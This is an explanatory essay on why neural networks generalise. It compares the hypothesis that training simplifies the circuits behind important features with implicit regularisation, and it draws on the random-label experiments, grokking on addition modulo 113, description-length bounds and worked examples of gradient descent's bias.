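# Do neural networks generalise by simplifying how they compute their important features? The hypothesis compared with implicit regularisation

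## Why it is puzzling that large networks generalise

A neural network generalises when it performs well on examples outside its training data. Neural networks, which underlie current image recognition and language models, generalise well, but there is no settled explanation of why. A large network can usually fit its training data in a great many ways, and many of them would be useless on new examples, so something must make the useful ones more likely. The established proposals are that the training algorithm may tend towards solutions with certain properties, or that simple solutions may make up more of the space of possible networks. The simplification hypothesis, which is newer and less tested, is that networks generalise because training simplifies the internal computation behind their most important features.

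### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A neural network is a mathematical function made of layers of simple operations. It takes an input, such as the pixels of an image, and returns an answer, such as "frog". The answer depends on the weights, which are adjustable numbers inside the layers. A small network has thousands of weights and a large one has billions. Training means choosing the weights using a score, called the loss, that measures how far the network's answers are from the correct ones. The training loss is the average loss over the training examples, and the test loss is the average over examples not used in training.

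Gradient descent is the usual way to bring the training loss down. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write one step of it as

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

θ(t) stands for all the weights after t steps, L for the training loss and η for the learning rate, a small number that sets the step size. The gradient ∇L points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so subtracting η∇L moves the weights a small step towards lower loss. Stochastic gradient descent, the version commonly used in practice, estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time. The formula does not include the test loss, so the network's good performance on new examples must have another source.

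One possible source is explicit regularisation, a penalty or restriction that the practitioner adds to training. Weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero at each step, is a common example. Another is implicit regularisation, also called implicit bias, which is the training algorithm's tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit equally well, with no penalty added. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) uses the wider term inductive bias for all the assumptions that lead a model from data to a function, including those from the network's architecture.

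### The random-label experiment

Statistical learning theory, the traditional theory of generalisation, uses the capacity of a class of functions, which is roughly how flexibly the class can fit arbitrary data. Straight lines have low capacity. If a line passes close to a hundred measured points, that is good evidence that it will pass close to the next one, because few sets of a hundred points lie close to any straight line. A curve with a hundred free coefficients can pass through any hundred points, so its fit is no evidence that it will pass close to the next one. The theory guarantees that, with high probability over the choice of training sample, every function in the class has an error rate on new data within ε of its error rate on the sample, where ε shrinks as the sample grows and increases with the capacity of the class. The difference between the two error rates is called the generalisation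 gap.

Neural networks had long seemed hard to reconcile with this theory; *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) traces the worry back to Bartlett in 1996. The present debate starts with an experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016). Zhang and colleagues trained several networks in the normal way on CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Then they trained the same networks, with the same settings, on a copy in which random labels replaced the true ones. One frog might be labelled "truck" and the next "ship", so there was no relation between images and labels left to learn. The table gives their results with data augmentation and weight decay switched off.

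| Network | Weights | True labels: training / test accuracy | Random labels: training / test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 100% / 85.75% | 100% / 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 100% / 76.07% | 99.82% / 9.86% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% / 52.39% | 100% / 10.48% |
| Plain network, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100% / 50.51% | 99.34% / 10.61% |

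Random guessing scores 10%, so the networks trained on random labels had learned almost the whole training set by heart and nothing that helped on new images. Fitting training examples in this way is called memorisation. Training took longer only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels and 0.11% on the test set. Zhang and colleagues also randomised only some of the CIFAR10 labels. The networks still fitted every training label, and test error rose steadily with the share of random ones. Apparently, a network can learn whatever regularity remains while memorising the exceptions.

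This counts against capacity as the explanation because any guarantee that depends only on the class of functions, the algorithm and the number of examples must hold for random labels as well as true ones. On random labels, the small Inception network had a generalisation gap of about 90 percentage points, so the guarantee has to allow a gap that large. On true labels, the gap was only about 14 points, even though the class of functions, the algorithm and the number of examples were the same. The guarantee still holds in that case, but it is too loose to explain why the gap was so much smaller.

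Low effective capacity does not explain why large networks generalise. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that if gradient descent could reach only a simple class of the functions an architecture can express, training on random labels would have got stuck at a high training error. Instead, the error fell to nearly zero. They add that the classical theorems remain correct, but large networks do not meet their conditions. The table also counts against the low-capacity explanation. The plain network with three hidden layers has the most weights of the four and fits both sets of labels perfectly, as the small Inception network does, yet it scores 33 points lower than that network on real test images.

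Explicit regularisation does not explain this generalisation either. The small Inception network scored 89.05% on the CIFAR10 test set with random cropping of the images and weight decay, only about three points more than without them. Removing regularisers made a bigger difference on ImageNet, where accuracy fell from 77.84% to 59.80%, but this was still far above the 0.1% expected by chance. Regularisers also did not reliably prevent memorisation. The ImageNet network still fitted 91.18% of random labels with weight decay and dropout, which randomly sets some of a layer's outputs to zero during training, although Small AlexNet failed to converge on random labels with weight decay. Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation may help but is neither necessary nor sufficient for generalisation, and suggested studying which solutions the training algorithm tends to find without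 it.

### How the experiment looks ten years on

The result has held up. The argument now is over how much it left unexplained.

It left open the possibility that a bound on the generalisation gap might depend on properties of the particular trained network, such as the size of its weights, and so differ for true and random labels. Several groups derived bounds of this sort. The essay *the other paper that killed deep learning theory* describes how Nagarajan and Kolter weakened the case for them in 2019. In small five-layer networks trained on handwritten digits, test error fell as the training set grew, while the bounds on it rose. Nagarajan and Kolter also trained a network to tell which of two spheres, with radii 1 and 1.1 in a high-dimensional space, a point lies on. It did well on new points. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and swapped its label, the network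 got every one of them wrong, because its decision boundary bulged around each training point far enough to take in both spheres. The bulges hardly affect accuracy on new points, but they make useless any guarantee that must hold for all functions at once. According to the essay, nobody has yet produced a bound that avoids this problem.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, thinks the mystery was overstated from the start. He fits the partly randomised CIFAR10 labels with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that is not a neural network, and gets the same pattern of perfect training fit and gradually worsening test accuracy. Even a polynomial of order 150 will fit pure noise and still behave sensibly on structured data, provided a penalty on its coefficients grows with their order. Older theorems cover such cases, he argues. One of them is

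R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ√[(log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / 2n]

where R(h) is the expected error of a function h on new data, R̂(h) its training error, n the number of training examples and Δ the range of the error measure. The inequality holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The important term is P(h), a weight assigned to h before anyone looks at the data. If P favours functions with short descriptions, a network that compresses into a small file gets a tight bound however many weights it has. Wilson cites a bound from the same family, by Lotfi and colleagues, that puts the CIFAR10 error of a network with millions of weights below 16.6%, with at least 95% probability. He also points out that many large language models are not overparametrised, which is to say that they have no surplus of weights over training data. For them the puzzle cannot rest on counting weights.

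Sterkenburg and colleagues distrust appeals to simplicity of this general kind. The classical theorems concern the simplicity of a class of functions, whereas the new accounts concern the simplicity of a single function. That depends on the language used to describe the function, since a different encoding can make a short description long. They know of no theorem that robustly connects any such notion of simplicity to generalisation.

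Wilson's inequality only partly explains why large networks generalise. It shows that a network which fits its data and compresses well will probably generalise. But it holds for any prior P chosen in advance, and its guarantee is stronger for the networks to which P gives higher probability. Favouring short descriptions in a particular code is one choice of P among many. The inequality also does not explain why training arrives at compressible networks, and Wilson treats it as an open question why larger networks seem to have a stronger bias towards compression. Simon and colleagues expect a scientific theory of deep learning and see parts of it already, but they write that no unified framework yet explains why networks perform as they do.

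### Addition modulo 113

This is hard to study in detail with photographs, because nobody can write down the correct rule for recognising a frog. Small arithmetic tasks, such as addition modulo 113, are easier. Addition modulo 113 works like a clock face with hours numbered 0 to 112, where counting past 112 returns to 0, so 60 + 70 gives 17. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 ordered pairs of numbers to add. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer, a small relative of the networks behind language models, on 30% of the pairs (about 3,830), leaving about 8,940 for the test.

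A lookup table and an algorithm can both get all 3,830 training pairs right. The table stores the answers and can only guess on any other pair, with a one in 113 chance of being right. The algorithm adds the two numbers and subtracts 113 if the result is 113 or more. Since both are perfect on the training pairs, the fit to those pairs gives no reason to choose one over the other. Many other functions fit equally well. Each of the roughly 8,940 unseen pairs could receive any of 113 answers, so the number of functions that agree with the training data is 113 multiplied by itself about 8,940 times. That number has more than 18,000 digits, and only one of the functions it counts is addition modulo 113.

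The network found it only late in training. Training accuracy quickly reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed low for thousands of epochs (passes through the training data), then rose to nearly 100% after around 10,000 epochs. This happened in all five runs, each from a different random start. Power and colleagues first reported such delayed generalisation, called grokking, in 2022. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes it as a long plateau in test loss followed by a sharp drop, and cites work that found grokking outside algorithmic tasks as well.

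Grokking is useful here because a single network goes from memorising to generalising while its architecture and training examples stay the same and its training accuracy has no room left to improve. However, Nanda and colleagues used weight decay, and their networks did not grok without regularisation, although they mention work by Thilak and colleagues arguing that grokking can occur without it. Because the networks that grokked were explicitly regularised, evidence from them may not apply to the image networks of Zhang and colleagues, which generalised with their explicit regularisers off.

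### Function and computation

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally and uses in later computation. For example, a network that processes images might represent an edge at a certain angle. A feature is important if removing it substantially raises the loss. The computation graph represents the network as nodes, which are components or features, connected by edges, which show how they influence one another. A circuit is a part of this graph that is sufficient to reproduce a given behaviour.

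The question of why a network generalises then has two parts: which input-output function it learned, and what internal computation produces that function. These are easy to confuse because the lookup table with 3,830 entries differs from the addition algorithm in both respects. But if the table were extended to all 12,769 pairs, it would give the same answer as the algorithm on every possible input. No test of their outputs could then distinguish them, even though they compute those outputs in almost entirely different ways. Trained networks show a milder version of this difference. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes work by Zhong and colleagues in which transformers solve modular addition by one of two algorithms, the "Clock" and the "Pizza".

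Test loss depends only on the function a network computes, so replacing a circuit with a far more complicated one that gives the same outputs would not change it. An explanation of generalisation by simple circuits must therefore also show why simpler computation leads to the right function. Explanations based on the norm of the weights or the flatness of the loss around them need a similar step, since quite different weights can produce the same function. The idea that simple functions fill more of parameter space is directly about functions, but it does not explain how a network computes the one it learns.

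## The proposal that training simplifies the computation of important features

The simplification hypothesis has no canonical statement. It is not among the 26 items in *Some conceptual alignment research projects*, a 2022 list by the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo of ideas he wanted someone to clarify or formalise. The closest item is a request for a paper that treats an AI system's generalisation to large-scale goals as an inductive bias, which is a different subject. A 2026 review of the list does not add the hypothesis.

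The closest existing idea to this hypothesis is the program-synthesis hypothesis, according to which deep learning works because it searches for simple algorithms, built from parts, that explain the data. This view is common among researchers at the large AI laboratories and in mechanistic interpretability, the field that reverse-engineers trained networks. Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, argues that networks come close to finding the smallest circuit that fits the data. *Envisioning Future Deep Learning Theories* (2021) models a network as a graph whose nodes are the features it can learn, with low-level features at the bottom and the final classes at the top. None of these proposals includes the whole claim that a network first computes its important features in a complicated way, then in a simpler way, and generalises as a result.

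### Four claims

That story contains four claims:

1. A small number of features matter much more to the loss than the rest.
2. Early in training, the network computes these features in a needlessly complicated way.
3. Further training makes the computation simpler.
4. The simplification causes the network to generalise.

Each claim can fail even if the ones before it are true.

The claim about importance depends on what counts as one feature. In a network that has memorised 3,830 sums modulo 113, removing one stored answer causes an error on only one training example, so no single entry is important. Removing all of them destroys everything the network has learned. The claim therefore holds only for the answer as a whole. In a network with many tasks, importance might also be divided among thousands of features, and simplifying the few most important ones would then not explain much.

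Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues found in 2019 that a linear classifier, which only takes weighted sums of its inputs, could explain almost all of a network's improvement in the first epochs. They argue that stochastic gradient descent learns increasingly complex functions during training. This seems to go against the hypothesis, but their result is about the function, and a simple function can still need many edges. A linear classifier for CIFAR10 has 30,720 weights (32 × 32 pixels × 3 colours × 10 classes). A network that recognised the same classes from a few shapes could have fewer edges, although its function would not be linear. The needlessly complicated stage might also come after the linear one, when the network starts to memorise exceptions. In modular addition, memorisation clearly comes before the algorithm.

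One reason to expect further training to simplify the computation is that only one training example strengthens a stored answer, whereas every example strengthens a circuit that handles them all. In *Shared Gradient Discovery and Superposition*, Mircea, Sadrtdinov and colleagues propose a mechanism of this kind for language models, in which gradients shared by several examples lead to shared solutions that generalise. However, a shared circuit need not be small, since every example could pass through the same thousand unnecessary edges. The examples also strengthen the circuit less as the training loss approaches zero, so any later simplification would need another cause.

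*The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* predicts the opposite. Once a network has a solution that lowers the loss reasonably well, improving it a little is easier than replacing it, even if the replacement would be simpler. Training should then tend to produce combinations of shallow circuits. This objection applies mainly to simplification by replacement, in which a different circuit takes over the same job, as when an addition algorithm replaces a lookup table. It is compatible with pruning, in which the same circuit loses edges.

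*MINAR* (2026), a study of networks that learn classical algorithms, describes a clear case of pruning. One network learned Bellman-Ford, a method for finding shortest paths, under an L1 penalty, which adds the absolute values of the weights to the loss and tends to drive unneeded weights to zero. The network did well on test data after about 1,000 epochs, but its circuit was then much larger than the final one and needed its extra weights to generalise. The weights that make up the final circuit did not generalise on their own until about epoch 3,000. In another example, a concise circuit appeared early, but the smallest one appeared only around epoch 18,000.

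Training did simplify the computation in this network, but the network generalised before the pruning, so the pruning cannot have caused the generalisation. A simplification before epoch 1,000 could still have caused it. The pruning also happened under an explicit penalty, so this case does not show that gradient descent would prune without one.

Another difficulty for the causal claim is that simpler solutions do not always generalise better. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) describes networks whose activation functions, the curves that units apply to their inputs, were learned separately for each dataset. These networks generalised better than those with standard activations, and the study attributes the improvement to more complex solutions. Sterkenburg and colleagues report a related argument that networks made of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero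 for the rest, are near-optimal for classifying images but inadequate for tasks such as learning from tables. Here too, the complexity is in the function, so the result does not directly contradict a claim about circuits. But if the right function for a task is complicated, a network that settles on a simpler one will get new examples wrong. The causal claim can therefore hold at most for tasks that have a simple solution.

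### Why a simpler computation should generalise

The best argument for a link between simplicity and generalisation comes from description length. Suppose that someone chooses a binary code for functions before seeing any data, and that no codeword is the beginning of another. Let K be the number of bits in a function's codeword. By Kraft's inequality, the values of 2^(−K) for all the functions add up to at most 1, so only a few functions can have short codewords.

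Now take a function whose error rate on new data is greater than ε. The probability that it gets n randomly drawn training examples all right is less than (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). A bad function can be lucky, but with many examples it has to be very lucky. The remaining danger is that there are so many bad functions that one of them will be lucky. To control this, allow each function a probability of δ × 2^(−K) of passing by luck. By Kraft's inequality, these allowances add up to at most δ. Setting e^(−εn) equal to δ × 2^(−K) and solving for ε gives

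test error ≤ (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds simultaneously for every function that makes no training errors. It is closely related to the inequality that Wilson uses, with 2^(−K) as the weight P(h) given to a function in advance.

In the modular addition task, n is 3,830. With δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3. One answer out of 113 takes about 6.8 bits to write down, so a table of 3,830 answers takes about 26,000 bits, even without recording which pairs the answers belong to. The bound is then about 4.7, which is useless because no error rate can exceed 1. More data would not help, because each new example adds another 6.8 bits to the table, so the bound stays at about 4.7.

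The description of an algorithm does not get longer as the training set grows. Suppose the code needs 1,000 bits to describe an algorithm that adds modulo 113. The bound on the error rate over all 12,769 pairs is then (693 + 3) / 3,830, or about 0.18. Since the training pairs are all correct, this allows errors on at most about 26% of the unseen pairs. Nanda and colleagues drew their training pairs without repeats, which makes it harder for a bad function to fit them all, so the bound still holds. The trained network did much better than the bound guarantees. For these values of n and δ, the bound is below 1 only if the description is shorter than about 5,500 bits.

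The figure of 1,000 bits is an assumption and would change with a different code. Sterkenburg and colleagues object to this dependence on language.

This argument applies to circuits because a list of a circuit's edges describes the function it computes. Suppose a network has 100 nodes and 8 bits are enough to record an edge's weight. Naming the two nodes at its ends takes about 13 bits, so each edge takes about 21 bits, and removing half the edges roughly halves the bound. A circuit of 47 edges takes about 1,000 bits to describe, and one of 260 edges already takes too many for the bound to be useful.

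This supports the hypothesis only under certain conditions. The circuit must get every training example right, since the bound applies to the function that the list describes. If the full network behaves differently from the circuit, the bound gives no guarantee about the network. The list must also include everything that affects the output. If a network simplifies one important feature but keeps thousands of other edges to store exceptions, the full description is still long. If the nodes are large components with many weights inside them, the description must include those weights too.

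Like Wilson's inequality, the bound does not explain why training would find the short description, since K does not appear in the formula for gradient descent. It also does not imply that a long description generalises poorly. For example, a table of all 12,769 answers takes about 87,000 bits and makes no errors.

The proposal is consistent with the random-label experiment. Writing down 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, and no code can shorten more than a tiny share of such lists. Training therefore cannot find a small circuit that fits these labels exactly, however long it continues.

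### What counts as the size of a circuit

To test whether training makes a computation simpler, researchers need a way to measure how simple it is. The hypothesis is about circuits, so the most direct measure is their size: the smallest number of edges that preserves a behaviour when all the other edges are ablated. To ablate an edge is to replace the signal it carries with something uninformative, such as zero or the signal's average over the data. In symbols,

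size = min |E′| such that D(f_E′, f) ≤ τ

where f is the network's behaviour, E′ is a set of edges to keep, f_E′ is the behaviour with all other edges ablated, D measures the difference between the two behaviours, and τ is the largest difference allowed. Other measures of complexity use the weights or the loss instead of the graph.

A tiny example network has inputs a, b and c and two hidden neurons. One neuron computes h = a + b, and the other computes k = c. The output is y = h + k. In the data, a and b vary between 0 and 1, but c is always 1. With neurons as nodes, the graph has five edges: a→h, b→h, c→k, h→y and k→y.

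If ablation means setting a signal to zero, all five edges are needed, since removing c→k or k→y lowers every output by 1. If it means replacing a signal with its average, those two edges can be removed because their signal is always 1 and so equals its average, which leaves three edges. If each layer is treated as a single node, the graph has only two edges, one from the inputs to the hidden layer and one from there to the output. Both are needed under either method, so counting edges at this level could never reveal a simplification inside the layers.

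Features that share neurons add another complication. A second network has varying inputs a, b and d and hidden neurons u = a + b + d and v = a + b − d. Its output is y = (u + v)/2, which equals a + b because d cancels out. Another part of the network could recover d from (u − v)/2, so each neuron carries both features, a + b and d. Eight edges lead to y. Removing any one of them, even d→u or d→v, changes the output, so all eight look necessary. Removing both d→u and d→v leaves the output unchanged, so six are enough. If the nodes are features instead of neurons, the circuit has three edges: from a and b to their sum, and from the sum to y.

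| Network | Nodes | Ablation | Edges counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Neurons | Set to zero | 5 |
| First | Neurons | Set to the average | 3 |
| First | Layers | Either | 2 |
| Second | Neurons | Either, testing one edge at a time | 8 |
| Second | Neurons | Either, testing edges together | 6 |
| Second | Features | Either | 3 |

Suppose the second network changed during training so that one neuron carried a + b and the other carried d. The number of edges in the circuit for y would fall from six to three if the nodes were neurons, but would stay at three if they were features. Whether training simplified the computation or only arranged it more tidily depends on which nodes one considers the right ones. A claim that circuits shrink is therefore meaningful only if the nodes, ablation method, behaviour and tolerance stay the same throughout training.

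Real networks have too many sets of edges to find the smallest circuit by trying them all. With 1,000 edges, there are 2^1000 sets. Fast methods score each edge by an approximation that ignores which other edges are present, and this can go wrong in the same way as it did with the d edges. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) describes a method that puts an adjustable mask on every edge, trains all the masks together by gradient descent and then rounds them to 0 or 1. The edges with a mask of 1 form the circuit. This method accounts for how edges interact, but it does not guarantee the smallest circuit. The circuit it finds gives only an upper limit on the size of the smallest circuit, so a fall in the measured size could also mean that the search worked better on the later network.

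Some behaviours may also have no small circuit. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues treat the existence of such circuits in language models as a hypothesis to test, and give formal criteria that a proposed circuit should meet.

### Deep learning as a search for programs

The program-synthesis hypothesis is broader than the simplification hypothesis. Its ideal is Solomonoff induction, a theory of learning from the 1960s in which the learner considers every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. No computer can do this exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program. According to the hypothesis, gradient descent does something similar by different means. Here, a program is a solution made of simple pieces that each work on only a few inputs. This restriction matters because a piece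 with access to all the inputs could be a lookup table.

The clearest evidence for the hypothesis is that researchers have found a trigonometric algorithm in the weights of networks that learn modular addition. Similarly, in one image network, the unit for cars gets its input from units for windows, wheels and car bodies. These cases show that networks can learn programs, but not that they usually do or that training favours short programs.

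The program-synthesis hypothesis does not require training to start from a complicated program either. In one speculative version, gradient descent reaches complex programs by building up from simpler ones. This would fit the results of Nakkiran and colleagues, but it is nearly the opposite of the simplification hypothesis's account of early training.

Supporters of program synthesis acknowledge two main problems. One is the representation problem, which is that programs are discrete but weights are continuous. Behaviour changes smoothly along a path through parameter space from a network with an extra subroutine to one without it, so there is no natural point at which the subroutine disappears. Counting edges has the same difficulty. As the weight on an edge decreases from 1 to 0, the edge drops out of the circuit when its effect falls below the tolerance τ, so the point at which it drops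 out depends on the chosen value of τ.

Degeneracy may be part of the answer. A network is degenerate when some changes to its weights leave its function unchanged. For example, if a neuron never fires, its outgoing weights have no effect and the network behaves like a smaller one. Networks with the same number of weights can therefore implement programs of very different sizes. The learning coefficient, from singular learning theory, measures this degeneracy.

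The search problem is how gradient descent could find short programs. Program length is not part of the loss, so it is unclear how gradient descent could favour short programs. It is also unclear how it could find them quickly, since it only uses information about the loss near the current weights, and known methods of searching through programs take exponential time or worse. Some supporters look for the answer in the map from weights to functions. The loss depends on the weights only through the function they produce, and it is usually a simple, bowl-shaped measure of that function's error that is the same for good and bad architectures. The map would then have to be what makes neural networks special. This argument assumes that the details of the optimiser matter little, which is disputed.

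Jacot has partial mathematical answers to both problems. He studies residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to the result so far. In simplified form, his measure of a network's complexity is

R(θ) = Σ |θᵢ| × ‖∂f/∂θᵢ‖

which multiplies the size of each weight by how strongly the output depends on it, and adds up the results. Heuristically, a network can keep its output within ε of the original with only about R²/ε² of its connections. If R is 10 and ε is 0.1, this comes to about 10,000 connections, however large the network was. (The rigorous proofs use a more complicated version of R.) Because R changes gradually with the weights but still limits the size of the circuit, nobody has to decide exactly when a subroutine disappears.

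Jacot notes that no known algorithm for finding the smallest circuit is much better than brute force. He considers functions that a circuit of about ε^(−γ) logic gates can approximate to within ε, so a larger γ means a harder function. When γ is greater than 2, this set is convex up to a constant factor, so mixing functions from it does not make them much more complex. This is encouraging because gradient descent does not get stuck in a poor local minimum when a problem is fully convex.

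The same γ determines how fast test error falls as the number of examples N grows. Squared error falls in proportion to N^(−2/(2+γ)), so ten times as much data reduces it by about 60% when γ = 3 but only about 21% when γ = 18. This links circuit size to generalisation more specifically than the description-length bound does.

However, Jacot guarantees only that minimising R gives a circuit no larger than the square of the smallest possible size, so where 1,000 gates would do, the result could have a million. More importantly, ordinary training does not explicitly minimise R, and Jacot leaves it to future work to prove that gradient descent converges on an approximately minimal circuit. His theorems concern the complexity of a complete network and the function it computes, not how the network computes particular features or how that changes during training.

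### Does only the function matter?

A basic objection to program synthesis is that generalisation depends on which function a network learns, not on how simply the network computes it. A complete lookup table generalises as well as a trigonometric algorithm that computes the same function. On this view, a theory of generalisation has to explain why training finds simple functions, and appealing to short programs adds nothing.

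According to the proposal, gradient descent has no direct access to the simplicity of a function. A function is simple if some short program computes it, but the network may compute it in a very different way. Each step of gradient descent starts from the network's current weights, which determine where it can go next. For example, suppose a network with two weights, p and q, computes f(x) = pqx. The settings p = q = 1 and p = 10, q = 0.1 give the same function and the same loss. But a small step of gradient descent changes pq by an amount proportional to p² + q², which is 2 in the first case and about 100 in the second. With the same step size, the second network's function therefore changes about fifty times as much as the first's.

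The two sides disagree less than they first appear to. Supporters of program synthesis accept that the bias that needs explaining is a bias towards certain functions, and propose that it arises from the search through programs. They also accept that this bias helps only because real tasks tend to have simple solutions, which is a fact about the world that a theory of networks cannot explain.

For the simplification hypothesis, this means that removing edges from a circuit can cause generalisation only if it changes the network's answers on new examples, or moves the weights to a position from which later training steps will change those answers.

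## What gradient descent prefers among solutions that fit

In very simple networks, a short calculation shows which of the many perfectly fitting solutions gradient descent reaches, so we can check whether that solution has the smallest circuit. It sometimes does, depending on how the network is built and where training starts.

### One equation and two weights

Take a network with two inputs and no hidden layer, whose output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. It has one training example, with inputs 1 and 2 and correct answer 5, so it fits whenever

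w₁ + 2w₂ = 5

If the loss is ½(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)², the gradient is the error, w₁ + 2w₂ − 5, multiplied by the inputs (1, 2). Every step therefore changes w₂ twice as much as w₁. Starting at (0, 0) with a learning rate of 0.1, the weights go to (0.5, 1), then (0.75, 1.5), then (0.875, 1.75). The error halves each time, and the weights approach (1, 2).

| Solution (w₁, w₂) | Euclidean norm | Sum of absolute values | Edges used |
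|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 2.24 | 3 | 2 |
| (0, 2.5) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| (5, 0) | 5 | 5 | 1 |

The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The solution (1, 2) has the smallest norm because the direction (1, 2) is at right angles to the line of solutions, so a path from the origin in that direction meets the line at its nearest point. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, note that gradient descent reaches the solution with the smallest norm for any number of weights if the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, the loss is squared error and training starts from the origin. A different starting point can lead to a different solution, and from (−1, 0.5) the same procedure ends at (0, 2.5).

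A preference for small norm is not the same as a preference for simple circuits. The least-norm solution here, (1, 2), does not have the fewest edges, because it uses both inputs and (0, 2.5) uses only the second. The two solutions are also different functions. For a new example with inputs 3 and 1, the solution (1, 2) gives 5 and the solution (0, 2.5) gives 2.5. If the correct answer depends only on the second input, gradient descent from the origin finds the least-norm solution but learns the wrong rule.

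### The same weights written as differences of squares

*Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) studies a network that can compute the same functions with different weights. The network replaces each wᵢ with uᵢ² − vᵢ² and trains u and v instead, which is equivalent to giving each input its own pair of hidden units. Every u and v starts at a small number α, so every wᵢ starts at 0, as before.

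The change affects how fast the weights grow. The slope of u² is 2u, so each u now grows at a rate proportional to its own size, and each v shrinks in the same way. With infinitely small steps (a limit called gradient flow), the solution for the two-weight example is

w₁ = α²(eˢ − e⁻ˢ)  and  w₂ = α²(e²ˢ − e⁻²ˢ)

where s starts at 0 and rises until the example fits. If α is large, the network fits while s is still small. The exponentials are then almost straight lines, w₂ is about twice w₁, and the result is close to (1, 2) again. If α is small, s has to become large before either weight matters, and by then e²ˢ is far bigger than eˢ.

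| Starting value α | w₁ | w₂ | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 2.04 | 2.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 2.42 | 2.58 |
| 0.01 | 0.016 | 2.49 | 2.51 |

As α shrinks, the weights approach (0, 2.5), which has only one edge and the smallest sum of absolute values of any solution that fits the data. Woodworth and colleagues proved more generally that if gradient flow fits the data, it reaches the fitting solution that minimises a certain function of the weights. This function approaches the sum of absolute values as α goes to zero and the sum of squares as α goes to infinity.

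How small α has to be depends on the data. In this example, making α ten times smaller makes w₁ about ten times smaller. If the inputs are 1 and 1.1 instead of 1 and 2, the two weights grow at nearly the same rate, and w₁ is still about 1.30 at α = 0.01 and 0.93 at α = 0.001. Woodworth and colleagues showed that α must be exponentially small for some problems. With three or more layers, α doesn't need to be nearly as small, which may be one benefit of depth.

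The solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights does not always have the fewest edges. Suppose there are three inputs and two training examples, (1, 0, 0.4) and (0, 1, 0.4), both with the correct answer 1. The weights (0, 0, 2.5) fit with one edge. The weights (1, 1, 0) need two edges but have a sum of only 2, so gradient descent from very small starting weights finds the two-edge solution. If the third input is recorded in different units, so that it is 1 instead of 0.4, gradient descent finds the one-edge solution, because (0, 0, 1) then fits with a sum of only 1. Circuit size does not depend on units in this way.

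The example also differs from the simplification hypothesis in that both w₁ and w₂ rise throughout training. One edge ends up nearly unused because its weight hardly grew, so there was no complicated early circuit for training to simplify. A trained network can therefore have a small circuit without having simplified a larger one.

The choice of α at the start of training can decide whether such a network generalises. Suppose only 5 of 10,000 inputs affect the answer. Ignoring constant factors, the number of examples needed to generalise is 5 × ln(10,000), or about 46, if α is very small, and 10,000 if α is large. With a large α and far fewer examples than that, the network still fits its training data perfectly but does not generalise.

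Networks with large initial weights are in what Woodworth and colleagues call the "kernel regime". Such a network acts like a linear model with fixed features, and training changes only how much each feature counts. In the "rich" regime, where the initial weights are small, the features themselves change. Training could therefore simplify how features are computed only outside the kernel regime. In experiments with deep non-linear networks, Woodworth and colleagues found that standard initial weights put networks right at the edge of the kernel regime, so we cannot simply assume, as the simplification hypothesis requires, that they are outside it.

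### Wide margins in classification

A classifier usually trains with the logistic or cross-entropy loss, which approaches zero as the network becomes more confident but never reaches it. The weights therefore keep growing, and training never arrives at a final solution that could have the smallest norm. The classifier's answers depend on the direction of the weights, since doubling all the weights of a linear classifier does not change which side of the boundary an example is on.

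Soudry and colleagues proved that the direction converges to the one with the widest margin, where the margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example. They assume a linear classifier, classes that some linear boundary can separate, a small enough step size, and a loss that falls off exponentially for examples on the correct side. The starting point does not matter. The result is

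w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where t counts training steps, ŵ is the smallest weight vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side, and ρ(t) is a remainder that becomes negligible compared with log t.

The nearest examples determine the direction because the loss is exponential. Suppose one example has a score of 10 and another a score of 20. They pull on the weights in proportion to e⁻¹⁰ and e⁻²⁰, so the nearer example pulls about 22,000 times as hard. This ratio grows as the weights grow, until only the examples closest to the boundary have any influence.

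Gradient descent converges to the widest-margin direction very slowly. The distance from it shrinks like 1/log t, where t is the number of steps, so halving the distance means squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. The loss falls much faster, like 1/t. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this slow convergence is why further training can improve a classifier long after it has fitted every training example.

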